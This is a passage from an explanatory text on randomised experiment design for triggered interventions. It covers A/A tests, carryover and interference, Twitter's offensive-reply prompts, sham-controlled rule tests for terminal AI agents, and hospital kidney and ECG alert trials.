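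An A/A test checks more of the system by treating both arms identically and looking for differences in the outcomes. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports an example from a trial of Javo, an AI sales agent, with 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites. Tannenbaum runs the company that operates Javo and does not claim that the statistics were independently reviewed. The system hashed each visitor's identifier with a salt for the site, and returning visitors kept their arm. For two months before the trial, every site ran the measurement code without an agent, and the A/A test passed on 98 of the 100. Tannenbaum does not give the threshold, but at the common 5% level about five sites would fail by chance.

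During the trial, two sites had a sample ratio mismatch, which Tannenbaum traced to consent banners that duplicated events. The analysis excludes the affected sessions, but the published totals still look wrong. Javo and a rival agent had equal shares of visitors on every site, but dividing the number of visitors who wrote to each agent by its reported engagement rate gives about 5.6 million visitors for Javo and 5.7 million for the rival, a gap of at least 80,000. If a hash split 11.3 million visitors evenly, the standard deviation of the difference would be about 3,400. The exclusions might explain the gap if they removed far more of Javo's visitors than the rival's, but Tannenbaum does not discuss the gap. A test on the combined counts would have detected it.

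Assigning loops by hash lets a team run as many A/A tests as it likes on existing data. The team takes loops from a period in shadow mode, assigns them with 1,000 different salts and tests for a difference in recovery each time. About 50 of the 1,000 tests should be significant at the 5% level. If the number is much higher, the standard errors are too small. With a design effect of 2.3, like the one assumed for Wink, an analysis that treats correlated detections as independent would produce nearly 200 significant results.

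## Prompts on offensive posts at Twitter

A hash can keep all detections of one loop in the same arm, but a nudge may still change how the agent handles its next loop. Twitter found such an effect in people when it showed a prompt to some users who were about to post an offensive reply. The prompt changed both that reply and what they wrote over the following weeks. If Twitter had randomised each reply separately, many of the unprompted replies would have come from people it had already prompted.

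### Six weeks in one arm

Twitter began testing the prompts on some iPhones in May 2020. A classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, checked each reply as the user tried to send it. If the classifier flagged the reply as offensive, the app showed a prompt to review it, and the user could send it anyway, edit it or delete it. Adweek's *twitter rolls out revamped prompts to curb harmful offensive replies* reports that Twitter later improved how the system accounted for the context of a conversation, then extended the prompts to English-language accounts on iPhones and Android phones.

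The main experiment in *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) covered 219,052 users. The system randomised users rather than individual replies, assigning each user to an arm when the classifier first flagged one of their replies and keeping them there for six weeks. The control arm was a silent holdout, in which the classifier went on flagging replies but the app showed no prompts.

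Twitter's *reconsidering tweets* reports that users sent 69% of prompted replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. These figures describe only the treatment arm. Prompted users posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than users in the control arm, which is much less than the 31% of prompted replies that they revised or cancelled. The figures can differ because a revised reply may still be offensive, and a user who cancels one offensive reply may write another.

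The prompts also affected later behaviour. According to Twitter's summary, users were 4% less likely to compose a second offensive reply after a single prompt, and prompted users were 20% less likely to compose five or more. The 20% figure is doubtful because the paper's table of results gives 12.9%, although its discussion also gives 20%. All these figures rely on the classifier's count, so a user who had only learned to misspell insults would appear to have improved.

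Prompted tweets received fewer offensive replies from other people. This shows that prompting one user can affect what others post, and some of those others may be in the control arm. The fall in total offensive replies doesn't show that people reacted more kindly to revised tweets, because cancelled tweets can't receive any replies.

### Two events per user

A small model shows how much the unit of assignment matters. Suppose each user has two events, and let A₁ and A₂ be 1 if the system prompts the user at the first and second event, and 0 if it stays silent. A prompt at the second event lowers the rate of offensive posts there by τ. A prompt at the first event lowers the rate at the second by c, which is the carryover. The rate at the second event is then

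Y₂ = b − τA₂ − cA₁

where b is the rate with no prompts at all.

If the system tosses a separate fair coin at each event, half of the users in each arm at the second event also had a prompt at the first. Carryover lowers the rate in both arms by c/2 and cancels out:

event-level difference = (b − c/2) − (b − τ − c/2) = τ

If the system tosses one coin per user, the user gets both prompts or neither:

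user-level difference = b − (b − τ − c) = τ + c

With b at 40%, τ at 4 points and c at 3 points, the four possible histories give these rates:

| First event | Second event | Offensive posts at the second event (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Silent | 40 |
| Silent | Prompt | 36 |
| Prompt | Silent | 37 |
| Prompt | Prompt | 33 |

The event-level experiment compares the average of 40 and 37 with the average of 36 and 33. The difference of 4 points is the immediate effect of the second prompt. The user-level experiment compares 40 with 33, and its difference of 7 points is how much the second event would differ if the feature were on for everyone instead of off, which the team needs to know before a launch.

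Switching the feature on prevents 4 offensive posts per 100 users at the first event and 7 at the second, or 11 in all. A team that doubled the event-level result would expect 8.

The team can still recover the missing 3 points from the event-level data. Among all users at the second event, those who received a prompt at the first have an average rate of 35%, and those who did not have 38%. The difference is c. This comparison is easy with two events, but ten events have over a thousand possible histories, so the team needs the kind of modelling that Sawarni and colleagues used for tool-call reviews.

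Assigning by user usually gives a less precise estimate, because two outcomes from the same person tend to be correlated, but the estimate may also be larger. If the correlation is 0.3, the design effect is 1.3 and the standard error rises by about 14%. The average effect per event rises by about 38%, from 4 points to 5.5, so the user-level experiment is more likely to detect it. If carryover works against the prompt, with c at −3, the average effect per event is only 2.5 points and the user-level experiment is less likely to detect it.

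### When the effects don't add up

The model assumes that a second prompt works equally well whether or not the user has had a first. People may instead stop reading a message that they have already seen. Adding a term for this gives

Y₂ = b − τA₂ − cA₁ − dA₁A₂

The event-level experiment now estimates τ + pd, where p is the probability of a prompt at the first event, and the user-level experiment estimates τ + c + d. If d is −3, an even split gives an estimate of 2.5 points at the event level and 4 at the user level. If the team prompts 90% of events, the event-level estimate falls to 1.3 points. The event-level estimate therefore depends on how often the system intervenes, as it did with the tool-call reviews.

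Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define the effects that the additive model does not separate. They write about doctors and other professionals who repeatedly get advice from an algorithm, but their definitions also apply to prompts.

| Effect at the second event | What it compares | Additive model (points) | With d = −3 (points) |
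|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First-ever prompt now, or no prompts | 4 | 4 |
| Habituation | Prompts at both events, or only now | 3 | 0 |
| Skilling | Prompt only at the first event, or no prompts | 3 | 3 |
| Global | Prompts at both events, or no prompts | 7 | 4 |

The skilling effect matters to a platform trying to teach its users, because it measures how they behave once the prompts stop. In the additive model, it equals the habituation effect. In the other case, the first prompt lowers the rate at the second event by 3 points if the system doesn't prompt again, but has no effect if it does.

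A user-level experiment with only two arms can't separate these effects. Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some people always get advice, some never do, and the rest start or stop at staggered times. It needs many people. In one simulation, where users came to rely more on the algorithm with experience, this design did better than randomising each decision only when there were more than about 833 decision-makers. When the carryover was twice as strong, about 175 were enough. Only 51 of the 274 trials of algorithmic advice in their review accounted for changes in behaviour with repeated exposure.

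Every user in the model also has a second event, whereas Twitter's prompts made a second offensive reply less likely. As with Wink, the analysis therefore has to start at each user's first flagged reply and count later ones as outcomes. Carryover may also fade. If it lasts a week, users who argue every day will show much more of it than users who argue once a month, so the user-level effect will depend on the proportion of each.

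### What later field tests found

Later experiments give less reason to expect lasting changes. In 2023, Reddit tested a feature that checks a draft against rules written by a community's moderators, such as one requiring every title to end with a question mark. If the draft breaks a rule, the feature shows a message or blocks the post. Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (*Post Guidance for Online Communities*, 2024) assigned 97,616 users to have the feature or not when they first opened the page for writing a post, and followed each for 28 days. Users with the feature submitted 13.0% fewer posts, but 5.8% more of their posts stayed up (95% interval 0.6% to 11.2%). The feature did not significantly change how often they visited, voted or contributed afterwards.

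Among users who submitted at least one post, those with the feature were active on 14% more days. This difference probably reflects who was left in the comparison rather than a lasting benefit, because the feature discouraged some people from posting, and those who persisted may have been keener from the start. A fair comparison includes all assigned users.

*Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested a more ambitious intervention, inviting Reddit users whose comments had been removed as toxic to talk to a chatbot about their behaviour. The 893 participants were randomised to one of five versions of the conversation or to a control group that agreed to take part but had no conversation. In the analysed transcripts, 21% of participants reflected on their behaviour to some degree, but here too, no version significantly reduced toxic behaviour over the next month.

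But the trial was too small to rule out an effect like Twitter's. If the six groups were about equal in size, the control group had about 150 people. If half of them posted something toxic in the following month, the standard error would be about 4.5 percentage points, even with all five chatbot groups pooled. A relative reduction of 4% or 6% would be only 2 or 3 points, too small to detect.

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials, with 100,000 users each, at Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. (Katsaros also worked on the Twitter experiment.) Nextdoor hid offensive content from readers instead of prompting the people who wrote it. The first trial reduced views of offensive comments by only 12%, because a neighbour had to report a comment before the system could hide it. The second scored content as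 soon as it appeared and reduced views of offensive posts by 95%. Neither trial significantly changed how often people visited or what they wrote, and sample size can't explain these results.

Filtering happens without the author's knowledge. Grüning and Katsaros cite a study at Facebook in which removing a comment and telling its author made similar comments less likely later, while hiding it had no significant effect. That fits the Twitter result, since people can hardly learn from an intervention they never notice. It also suggests that carryover depends heavily on the kind of intervention, so a team can't use another platform's value of c.

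Platforms still use triggered warnings. Roblox's *rethinking chat for fun gameplay civility* (2026) describes real-time warnings that the gaming company introduced in May 2025. Au-Yeung registered a newer trial, *Timely Feedback and Toxic Communication*, of reminders sent after toxic messages on an online collaboration platform. Like Twitter's trial, it randomises by user, assigning each one at their first toxic message. Its planned end date in the registry is February 2026.

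### Carryover within a unit and interference between units

Carryover occurs when an intervention affects later events in the same unit, such as when a Twitter prompt makes a user more polite the following week. Interference occurs when one unit's arm affects another unit's outcome, such as when a prompt stops one user from insulting a second user, who therefore doesn't write an angry reply.

Assigning by user handles the first of these but not the second. Suppose that prompts lower a user's own rate of offensive posts by 7 points, and that everybody's rate also falls as more of the other users get prompts, by 2 points once all of them have them. In an experiment with an even split, this spillover lowers the rate by about 1 point in both arms. The difference between the arms is therefore still 7 points, although a full launch would lower the rate by 9.

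Interference can also make a feature look better than it is. In Reddit's experiment, posts written with guidance received 28.6% more comments and 36.1% more upvotes than the others. Both kinds of post competed for readers in the same communities. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues warn that the gains may shrink once every post has had guidance, because part of the extra attention was drawn away from posts in the control arm.

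The simplest case with AI agents is guidance that stays in the context window, the text a model reads before each step. Wink puts its guidance into the agent's conversation. If the system nudges one stall and holds out the next, the agent receives nothing new during the second stall but may still have the first nudge in its context. To compare an agent that gets nudges with one that never does, the team has to assign each whole run to one condition or the other.

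Assigning by run is not enough if the agent remembers earlier runs. Wang and Baiocchi's framework assumes a fixed algorithm, and they note that language models can violate this assumption by adapting as they accumulate context about a user's preferences and goals. If the agent keeps such a memory for each user, the team has to assign by user, just as it has to assign by a hash of the repository when agents share project notes.

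Agents working in the same repository can affect each other even without shared memory. If a nudged agent repairs a broken test that would have stalled a held-out agent, the held-out agent does better because of the nudge, and the measured benefit shrinks. If the nudged agent instead makes hasty changes that break other agents' work, the nudge looks better than it is. The natural unit of randomisation here is the repository, or the team if its members work across several repositories.

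Whether an effect counts as carryover or interference therefore depends on the unit. If each session is a unit, a lesson that passes from one session to the next through a shared memory is interference and distorts the comparison. Treating the whole memory store as the unit makes that lesson carryover, which the comparison includes. Wang and Baiocchi similarly recommend assigning whole groups or sites together in hospitals where doctors influence one another or compete for beds.

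There are fewer units to randomise when each unit is larger. Suppose 2,000 users in 100 teams have 10,000 stalls, with five per user and 100 per team. The correlation is 0.3 between stalls of the same user and 0.02 between stalls of different users in the same team.

| Unit of assignment | Number of units | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 2,000 | 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 | about 4,500 |
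| Team | 100 | 1 + 4 × 0.3 + 95 × 0.02 = 4.1 | about 2,400 |

Assigning by team roughly halves the amount of useful data, even though users in a team hardly resemble one another. Adding users to the existing teams soon stops helping. With a within-team correlation of 0.02, 100 teams can't provide more information than 100/0.02, or 5,000, independent stalls, however many users they contain. Getting more precision than that from a team-level experiment requires more teams.

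## Nudges for terminal agents, tested against a sham

A silent holdout compares agents that get a nudge with agents that get nothing. If the nudged agents do better, the advice may have helped, or any interruption at that moment might have worked as well. Distinguishing these explanations requires a sham (or placebo) control, in which some agents receive a message at the same moment but without the specific advice.

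In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) tested rules for command-line terminal agents against both kinds of control. They co-founded Failproof AI, which makes the software that runs the rules, so they have a financial interest in the result.

### Rules written from failures

The rules target agents that solve a task and then lose the solution. In one task, an agent has to set up a server that stores a value and returns it on request. The agent writes the server, starts it, stores 42, gets 42 back and finishes. The server runs inside the agent's terminal session, so it shuts down when the session ends, and the program that checks the task can't connect to it.

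Each rule has an eligibility condition and a runtime trigger. Eligibility depends only on the task description. The service-persistence rule applies if the description contains phrases about a server or similar service that must stay reachable. The runtime trigger depends on what the agent has done so far, and the system can check it when the task arrives, before each command and when the agent tries to stop. For the service-persistence rule, the system tracks whether the agent has launched a service, detached it from the session and tested it afterwards with a separate command. If the agent has launched a service but tries to stop without both detaching and testing it, the system prompts it to relaunch the service in a new session and test it again. In the example, the agent did so and passed all seven checks.

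Other rules deny an action instead of giving advice. When a task involves recovering a damaged database, the system blocks any command that might alter the database until the agent has made a complete copy. Most rules can fire only once per attempt, but this denial repeats until the copy exists.

To write the rules, Agarwal and Jain ran the agent twice on each task in the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark and read the failed attempts, looking for cases where the agent seemed able to solve the task but had left out a step. They had to revise the triggers several times. According to a comment in the published code, one version of the service rule treated every Python or Node script as a server and fired in 82 of 178 trials. After testing 13 configurations on one model, they froze a set of 11 rules.

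Agarwal and Jain then tested these rules on tasks from the same benchmark, so the results don't show how well the rules would work elsewhere. They state that the rules contain no task names or paths to the tasks' files. But the published code checks for a file called "hello.html", a folder called "/git/server" and a file called "mystery.c", which look like details of particular tasks.

### Five arms on thirty tasks

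The main experiment used GPT-5.6 Terra, the mid-priced model of three, on 30 tasks. At least one rule was eligible for 14 of the tasks, and the other 16 were outside every rule's scope. The agent attempted each task twice in each of five arms, for a total of 300 attempts, and the order of the arms was randomised.

| Arm | What the agent receives | Success on the 14 eligible tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
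| Real rules | Specific advice or a denial when a rule's trigger is met | 60.7 |
| No message | Nothing | 39.3 |
| Sham | General review text of similar length, at the moments when a real rule would fire | 35.7 |
| Constant verification | An instruction to verify the result when it tries to stop, on every task | 39.3 |
| Reconsideration | A general request to reconsider the solution, on every task | 42.9 |

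Looking only at the eligible tasks is fair, as in a triggered analysis, because eligibility depends on the task description, which no arm can change. On the other 16 tasks, the agent passed 21 of 32 attempts with the real rules, 20 with no message and 19 with the sham. No rule applied to these tasks, so we would expect differences this small by chance. With constant verification the agent passed only 16, a possible sign that asking it to check everything does some harm.

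Rate limits at the model's provider interrupted the second round of attempts. In that round, 25 of the 30 results for the arm with no message come from the original run, while almost all of those for the real rules and the sham come from a later rerun. The comparison of the real rules with the sham is therefore sound, but half of the comparison with no message uses results from different times. Agarwal and Jain assume that the provider did not change the model between the runs, which they cannot verify.

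They also report a larger gain on the same 14 tasks, from 35.7% to 71.4%. That would put Terra ahead of the more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 64.3% without rules. Those figures come from runs on different dates, and the 95% interval for the difference between the two models, −21.4 to 35.7 points, is too wide to tell which is better.

### Why the interval and the p-value seem to disagree

Agarwal and Jain chose in advance to make the real rules versus the sham their main comparison. The difference is 25.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.1 to 46.4 and a p-value of 0.061. The interval excludes zero even though the p-value is above 0.05 because the two come from different calculations.

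The interval comes from a bootstrap. A program draws 14 tasks at random from the 14 with replacement, so a task can appear more than once or not at all, and averages their differences. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. The p-value comes from a permutation test. If the real rules were no better or worse than the sham, each task's difference would be equally likely to have the opposite sign. The program therefore flips the signs at random and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

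An invented pattern shows how the two can diverge. Suppose that nine tasks had the same result in both arms, three had one more success with the real rules and two had two more. That makes 7 extra successes in 28 attempts, or 25 points. Only the five tasks that differ can change sign, so there are 32 equally likely combinations. Two of these, all positive and all negative, are as extreme as the actual result:

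p = 2/2⁵ = 0.0625

A bootstrap sample can average zero only if it misses all five of these tasks. This has probability (9/14)¹⁴, or about 0.2%, so zero lies well outside the interval. This pattern gives exactly the published interval and almost exactly the published p-value.

With only five tasks that differ between conditions, the p-value cannot be below 0.0625. Agarwal and Jain reached this limit in a separate test of the service rule with Sol, which used seven tasks with three attempts each. Successes rose from 7 to 19 out of 21, and all five tasks that changed improved, but the p-value was still 0.063. In the main experiment, the 21.4-point gain over no message has a p-value of 0.032, even though it is smaller than the gain over the sham. Six tasks with one extra success each would give a p-value of 2/64, or 0.031.

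The interval is also somewhat too narrow, because this kind of bootstrap interval is too short in small samples (Hesterberg 2014, *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*). Hesterberg's correction for 14 tasks would use roughly the middle 97.5% of the averages instead of the middle 95%. In the invented pattern, this raises the upper limit to 50 points, but the interval still excludes zero.

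Agarwal and Jain describe the effect as large but not settled, which seems right. Both calculations count each task as one observation, so testing more tasks is the best way to settle it.

### From the risky state to the outcome

Agarwal and Jain followed each attempt through a four-stage "funnel" to see how the rules worked. They recorded whether the risky state arose (for example, an agent about to stop with its server still tied to the session), whether a message or denial followed, whether the agent did what the rule was meant to achieve, and whether the attempt passed. They measured the third stage with a program, written before the experiment, that searched every arm's command logs for the same signs. It could not classify four attempts in each arm.

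| Arm | Risky state arose | System intervened | Agent took the intended step | Agent passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real rules | 26 of 28 | 25 of 28 | 22 of 24 | 17 of 28 |
| No message | 25 of 28 | none | 11 of 24 | 11 of 28 |
| Sham | 26 of 28 | 26 of 28 | 13 of 24 | 10 of 28 |
| Constant verification | 25 of 28 | 28 of 28 | 14 of 24 | 11 of 28 |
| Reconsideration | 24 of 28 | 28 of 28 | 12 of 24 | 12 of 28 |

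The risky state arose about equally often in every arm. If it had arisen less often with the real rules, the agents with those rules might have passed more often just because they ran into less trouble. The arms differ mainly in what the agents did once it arose. They took the intended step in 22 of 24 attempts with the real rules, but in only 13 of 24 with the sham, barely more than with no message.

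Taking the intended step did not guarantee success. One task required the agent to write a program that behaves like an existing compiled one. With the real rules, the agent compared the two programs' outputs in both attempts, but it failed both times because it could not write the program. Two groups of tasks account for six of the seven extra successes with the real rules compared with the sham. On the six service tasks, the agent passed 7 of 12 attempts with the real rules and 3 of 12 with the sham. On the two database tasks, it passed 4 of 4 with the real rules and 2 of 4 with the sham.

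Within the arm with the real rules, comparing attempts by whether the agent took the intended step is misleading, probably because the two groups contain different tasks. The agent passed 12 of the 22 attempts in which it took the step and 5 of the other 6, which would suggest that the advice does harm. Four of those six are the attempts that the program could not classify, and they come from tasks on counting tokens and listing answers.

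Comparing only the attempts in which a rule fired can also mislead, because an earlier message can affect which attempts trigger a rule, as with Wink's later detections. Agarwal and Jain use such comparisons only to study how the rules work, and estimate the effect from all 28 attempts in each arm.

### What a sham adds to a silent holdout

The effect of the real rules compared with no message is the sum of two parts:

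real − nothing = (real − sham) + (sham − nothing)

21.4 = 25.0 + (−3.6)

A silent holdout measures the left-hand side, which is the whole effect of intervening, including the interruption. A team needs this number to decide whether to switch the rules on. The sham separates the effect of the content from that of the interruption. If the sham had done as well as the real rules, the team could have replaced all 11 with one general reminder. But comparing the rules only with the sham can mislead a team about whether to launch them. If interruptions lowered the success rate by 20 points, rules that beat the sham by 25 points would raise it by only 5 points over no intervention.

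The interval for the effect of the interruption runs from −17.9 to 10.7 points, so this experiment can't show whether interruptions help or harm. Adding a sham to a live experiment also reduces precision. With three equal arms instead of two, each gets a third of the events instead of half, which raises the standard error of each comparison by about 22%.

The sham also gave only a general instruction where a real rule would deny a command, because repeated denials without a reason could have left the agent stuck. On the two database tasks, the comparison therefore combines the effects of the wording and of blocking the command. Without those tasks, the real rules' advantage over the sham falls from 25.0 to 20.8 points.

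A sham may also contain something that works. *Considerations of trial design and conduct in behavioral interventions*, a review of trials for chronic pain, warns that control treatments designed to seem credible may include active ingredients by accident. General advice to review one's work could easily be such an ingredient. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) avoids this by using a placebo text that contains no advice. In one of its experiments, a simulated financial agent receives instructions that define its persona. One arm gets them only at the start, another gets them again at every step, and the placebo arm gets a legal notice of the same length in place of the repeated instructions. A classifier applied to the agent's explanations gave the intended persona a probability of 66.5% with no repetition, 62.7% with the placebo and 87.3% with the repeated instructions.

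The better control depends on what the trial is meant to test. Comparison with a legal notice shows whether the instructions do more than any text of that length, while comparison with general review advice shows whether specific advice does more than a reminder to check. *Control intervention design for preclinical and clinical trials*, a set of recommendations from stroke researchers, also advises choosing the control to fit the research question.

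In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) designed a particularly careful test for agents that carry out security tasks in simulated networks. They generate each network from a numbered seed and run the agent on it three times: with no message, with a "rescue" message and with a placebo. The rescue message explains which services use which protocol, because confusion about this seemed to hold the agents back. The placebo has the same number of bytes and lines but no useful information. Both messages arrive after the agent's second completed command, regardless of how the run is going. The main comparison is between rescue and placebo, because it separates the effect of the information from the effect of inserting a message.

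### Running the same task again

Both experiments run the same task in every arm, which is possible only on a benchmark. Each task serves as its own control, but chance still affects the results. In Agarwal and Jain's runs without a policy, each model passed exactly one of two identical attempts on 16 to 19 of the 87 tasks. When they compared Terra with and without the rules on all 87 tasks, it passed more often with the rules on 21 tasks and less often on 11. The rules had fired on only 15 tasks, so at least 17 of these 32 changes were not caused by an intervention.

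A team that tests a rule only by rerunning failed tasks will credit the rule with successes that were due to luck. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTether*, reran 123 failed customer-service tasks up to three times with no guidance, and the agent solved 53 of them. A comparison with a control arm can still mislead if it has too few runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, with 52 runs for each combination of agent and model. Comparisons based on three runs of each combination put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Reliably detecting the differences between agents would take roughly 39 to 113 runs per arm.

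Shao and colleagues analyse their pairs with McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs that disagree. If the message makes no difference, chance should produce about as many disagreements in one direction as in the other. Zhao and colleagues used the same test to see whether correcting an agent during a rerun adds anything to guidance at the start. Of 83 failed banking tasks, the agent solved 13 only with the corrections and 3 only without them. The p-value is 0.021. (These counts can't be read as recovery and disruption rates, because some of the disagreements are due to chance.)

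If the rules help equally on every task, a comparison that uses the same tasks in both arms needs only about 40% as many attempts for the same precision as one that uses different tasks. This estimate comes from the repeated runs of Terra without rules, where 16 of 87 tasks had different results in two identical attempts. Half that share, 0.092, estimates the variance of the pass-or-fail result within a task. With a success rate of 64.4%, the variance over all attempts is 0.644 × 0.356, or 0.229. The variance within a task is therefore about 40% of the variance over all attempts.

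Even two attempts at the same task may differ before any rule fires. Bjarnason and colleagues found that identical runs often diverge within the first few percent of their text. One experiment in *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) removes this difference by saving a coordinating agent's work up to its message to a second agent and starting every run from that saved work. The second agent then receives the original message, no message, a neutral text with the same number of words, the original message labelled as coming from a different sender, or the original message only after the second agent has committed to an action.

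A team can't do this pairing on live traffic, so it needs many different stalls to average out the differences between tasks. But those stalls come from the agents' real work rather than a benchmark.

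## When an alert about a person in danger may be withheld

When a team leaves a stalled coding agent alone, the worst likely result is a failed task. Other detectors flag people in danger, such as a hospital patient whose kidneys are failing or an app user whose posts suggest a mental health crisis. People in the holdout may die without a response that works, but people in the treatment arm may die from one that does harm. Hospitals have run randomised trials of such alerts on thousands of patients, with very different results.

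### Two trials of a kidney alert

Acute kidney injury is an abrupt loss of kidney function. It occurs in about 15% of hospital patients and has no symptoms, but it raises the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. Doctors often miss it, but a hospital's record system can diagnose it from blood test results and alert them.

Wilson, Shashaty and colleagues (2015), in *Automated, electronic alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested such an alert at the University of Pennsylvania's hospital, with 1,201 patients in the alert arm and 1,192 in usual care. The system texted the patient's clinician and the unit's pharmacist. It did this once per patient, when the test results arrived, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *An Electronic Alert System for In-Hospital Acute Kidney Injury*. After seven days, the arms did not differ on the main outcome, which combined dialysis,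 death and the change in creatinine. In the alert arm, 5.9% of patients had died, compared with 5.1% in usual care, a difference that chance could easily explain.

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports the second trial, which covered six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. The record system checked a patient's results whenever somebody opened the chart. When a patient first met the criteria, the system randomly assigned the patient to one arm for the rest of the trial. In the alert arm, a pop-up appeared each time a clinician with authority to order treatment opened the chart. In the control arm, a silent holdout, the system logged the alerts without displaying them.

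Assigning by patient kept all of a patient's repeated detections in the same arm. The 6,030 patients generated 226,316 alerts, including silent ones, or about 38 each. Comparing the number of alerts between arms would be unfair, because answering a pop-up stopped it for 48 hours and clinicians could not answer silent alerts.

| Hospitals | Patients | Outcome within 14 days | Alert (%) | No alert (%) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
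|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 6,030 | Worse kidney injury, dialysis or death | 21.3 | 20.9 | 1.02 (0.93 to 1.13) |
| Four teaching | 5,265 | Death | 7.9 | 9.0 | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |
| Two non-teaching | 765 | Death | 15.6 | 8.6 | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |

Overall the alert made no difference, but at the two non-teaching hospitals 59 patients died in the alert arm and 33 in the control arm. Wilson and colleagues grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results, which makes a chance finding more likely. Adjusting for the patients' condition at assignment also lowers the relative risk from 1.82 to 1.58. However, before alerts began at these two hospitals, the protocol already included a test for differences between hospitals, and the p-value for the deaths is 0.003. The death rate there two years earlier was 8.6%, the same as in the control arm, so the control arm's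 rate was not unusually low.

Nobody found a mechanism for the deaths. Clinicians in the alert arm ordered intravenous fluids slightly more often (38.4% versus 34.8%), and too much fluid can harm a patient, but this did not explain them. Wilson and colleagues call the finding hypothesis-generating and warn against blaming the hospitals' non-teaching status.

Later studies have not settled whether kidney alerts help. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied an alert combined with recommended treatments for 2,208 patients. Care changed, but outcomes did not improve. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies and found no reduction in deaths, though fewer patients got worse. More specific advice may do better. Wilson's next trial sent alerts about patients who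 were taking drugs that could damage their kidneys. Zoler's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* reports that clinicians stopped more of these drugs and that one subgroup had better outcomes.

### Clinicians with patients in both arms

Unlike a drug, an alert acts on a clinician who also treats other patients. Wang and Baiocchi point out that trials of algorithmic advice often leave this difference implicit. In the 2021 trial, the alerts, including silent ones, reached 3,632 clinicians, typically seven per patient. A doctor who sees an alert for one patient may then check another patient's creatinine more carefully. If the second patient is in the control arm, the measured effect shrinks.

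Suppose that this learning passes a share c of the alert's effect on to the control patients. The trial then measures only 1 − c of the effect, and to detect it as reliably it needs

sample size = original sample size / (1 − c)²

Wilson and colleagues enlarged their trial by 20% to allow for such contamination. That increase compensates for a c of about 9%. If c were 30%, they would have needed twice as many patients. A larger sample also doesn't correct the estimated effect, which stays too small. To look for signs of learning, Wilson and colleagues tested whether the effect changed during the trial and found no evidence that it did (p = 0.90).

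Contamination can also make an alert look better than it is. If pop-ups draw a doctor's time towards the patients they flag, control patients may get less of it. This is interference, as between Twitter's users, and the usual remedy of randomising larger units is hard to apply here. If clinicians were randomised, a patient with seven of them could have some in each arm, and randomising whole hospitals would have left Wilson and colleagues with only six units.

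### An electrocardiogram alert with fewer deaths

A trial in Taiwan had a much more encouraging result (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*). It used an AI model that reads an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and predicts the patient's risk of death. The trial randomised 15,965 individual patients in the care of 39 physicians. If a patient in the alert arm had a higher risk score than 95% of a reference population, the system immediately messaged the physician's phone. The message gave the warning and asked the physician to attend to the patient intensively (quoted in Iapoce, 2024, *AI-Enabled Electrocardiogram Alert Intervention Reduces All-Cause Mortality*). Control patients had routine care.

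Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert arm and 4.3% in the control arm had died. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which patients died, was 0.83 (95% interval 0.70 to 0.99). Among patients with high-risk electrocardiograms, about a tenth of the total, it was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). Lin and colleagues had planned this second comparison, a triggered analysis, in advance. They could make it because they also had the model's scores for the control patients.

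*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review published in August 2026, includes no other randomised trial with a mortality benefit as its primary outcome. The result calls for caution because the interval for all patients nearly includes 1, and many of the authors may profit from sales of the algorithm. Deaths from heart disease among high-risk patients fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, which seems too large an effect for a phone message. If each arm had about 800 high-risk patients, these rates correspond to roughly 19 deaths and 2 deaths. The interval for the hazard ratio runs from 0.01 to 0.56. High-risk patients in the alert arm also received more intensive care. If intensive care places were short, some of these patients may have taken places that control patients would otherwise have had.

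The kidney alert gave doctors a diagnosis that anyone could make from the chart, while the electrocardiogram alert gave them a prediction they probably couldn't have got any other way. That may be why only the electrocardiogram alert seems to have saved lives, though a comparison between two programmes of trials in different countries can't establish this.

### Consent and minimal risk

None of the patients in the 2021 kidney trial had agreed to take part. Wilson explains why in *The challenge of minimal risk in e-alert trials* (BMJ, 2021). An ethics board could waive consent on three conditions: the alert must not infringe the patients' rights or welfare, the study must be impossible to run in practice if consent is required, and the risk must be minimal. The second condition was easy to meet, because to get consent the researchers would have had to tell control patients that they had a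 kidney injury and then ask them not to mention it to their doctors.

The third condition also seemed easy to meet. According to Coons, the board discussed whether an inexperienced doctor might react badly to an alert, but accepted that the alert contained no new information and directed no particular treatment. After the deaths at the non-teaching hospitals, Wilson and colleagues wrote that the assumption of minimal risk had proved incorrect. The condition is awkward for any trial of this kind, because teams run such trials when they do not know the risk.

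The case against a silent holdout is that the team withholds a response it expects to be helpful from people who have not agreed to this, can't object, and may be in crisis. A company that holds out users in distress also has a commercial interest in the result, which makes it a poor judge of whether the risk is acceptable.

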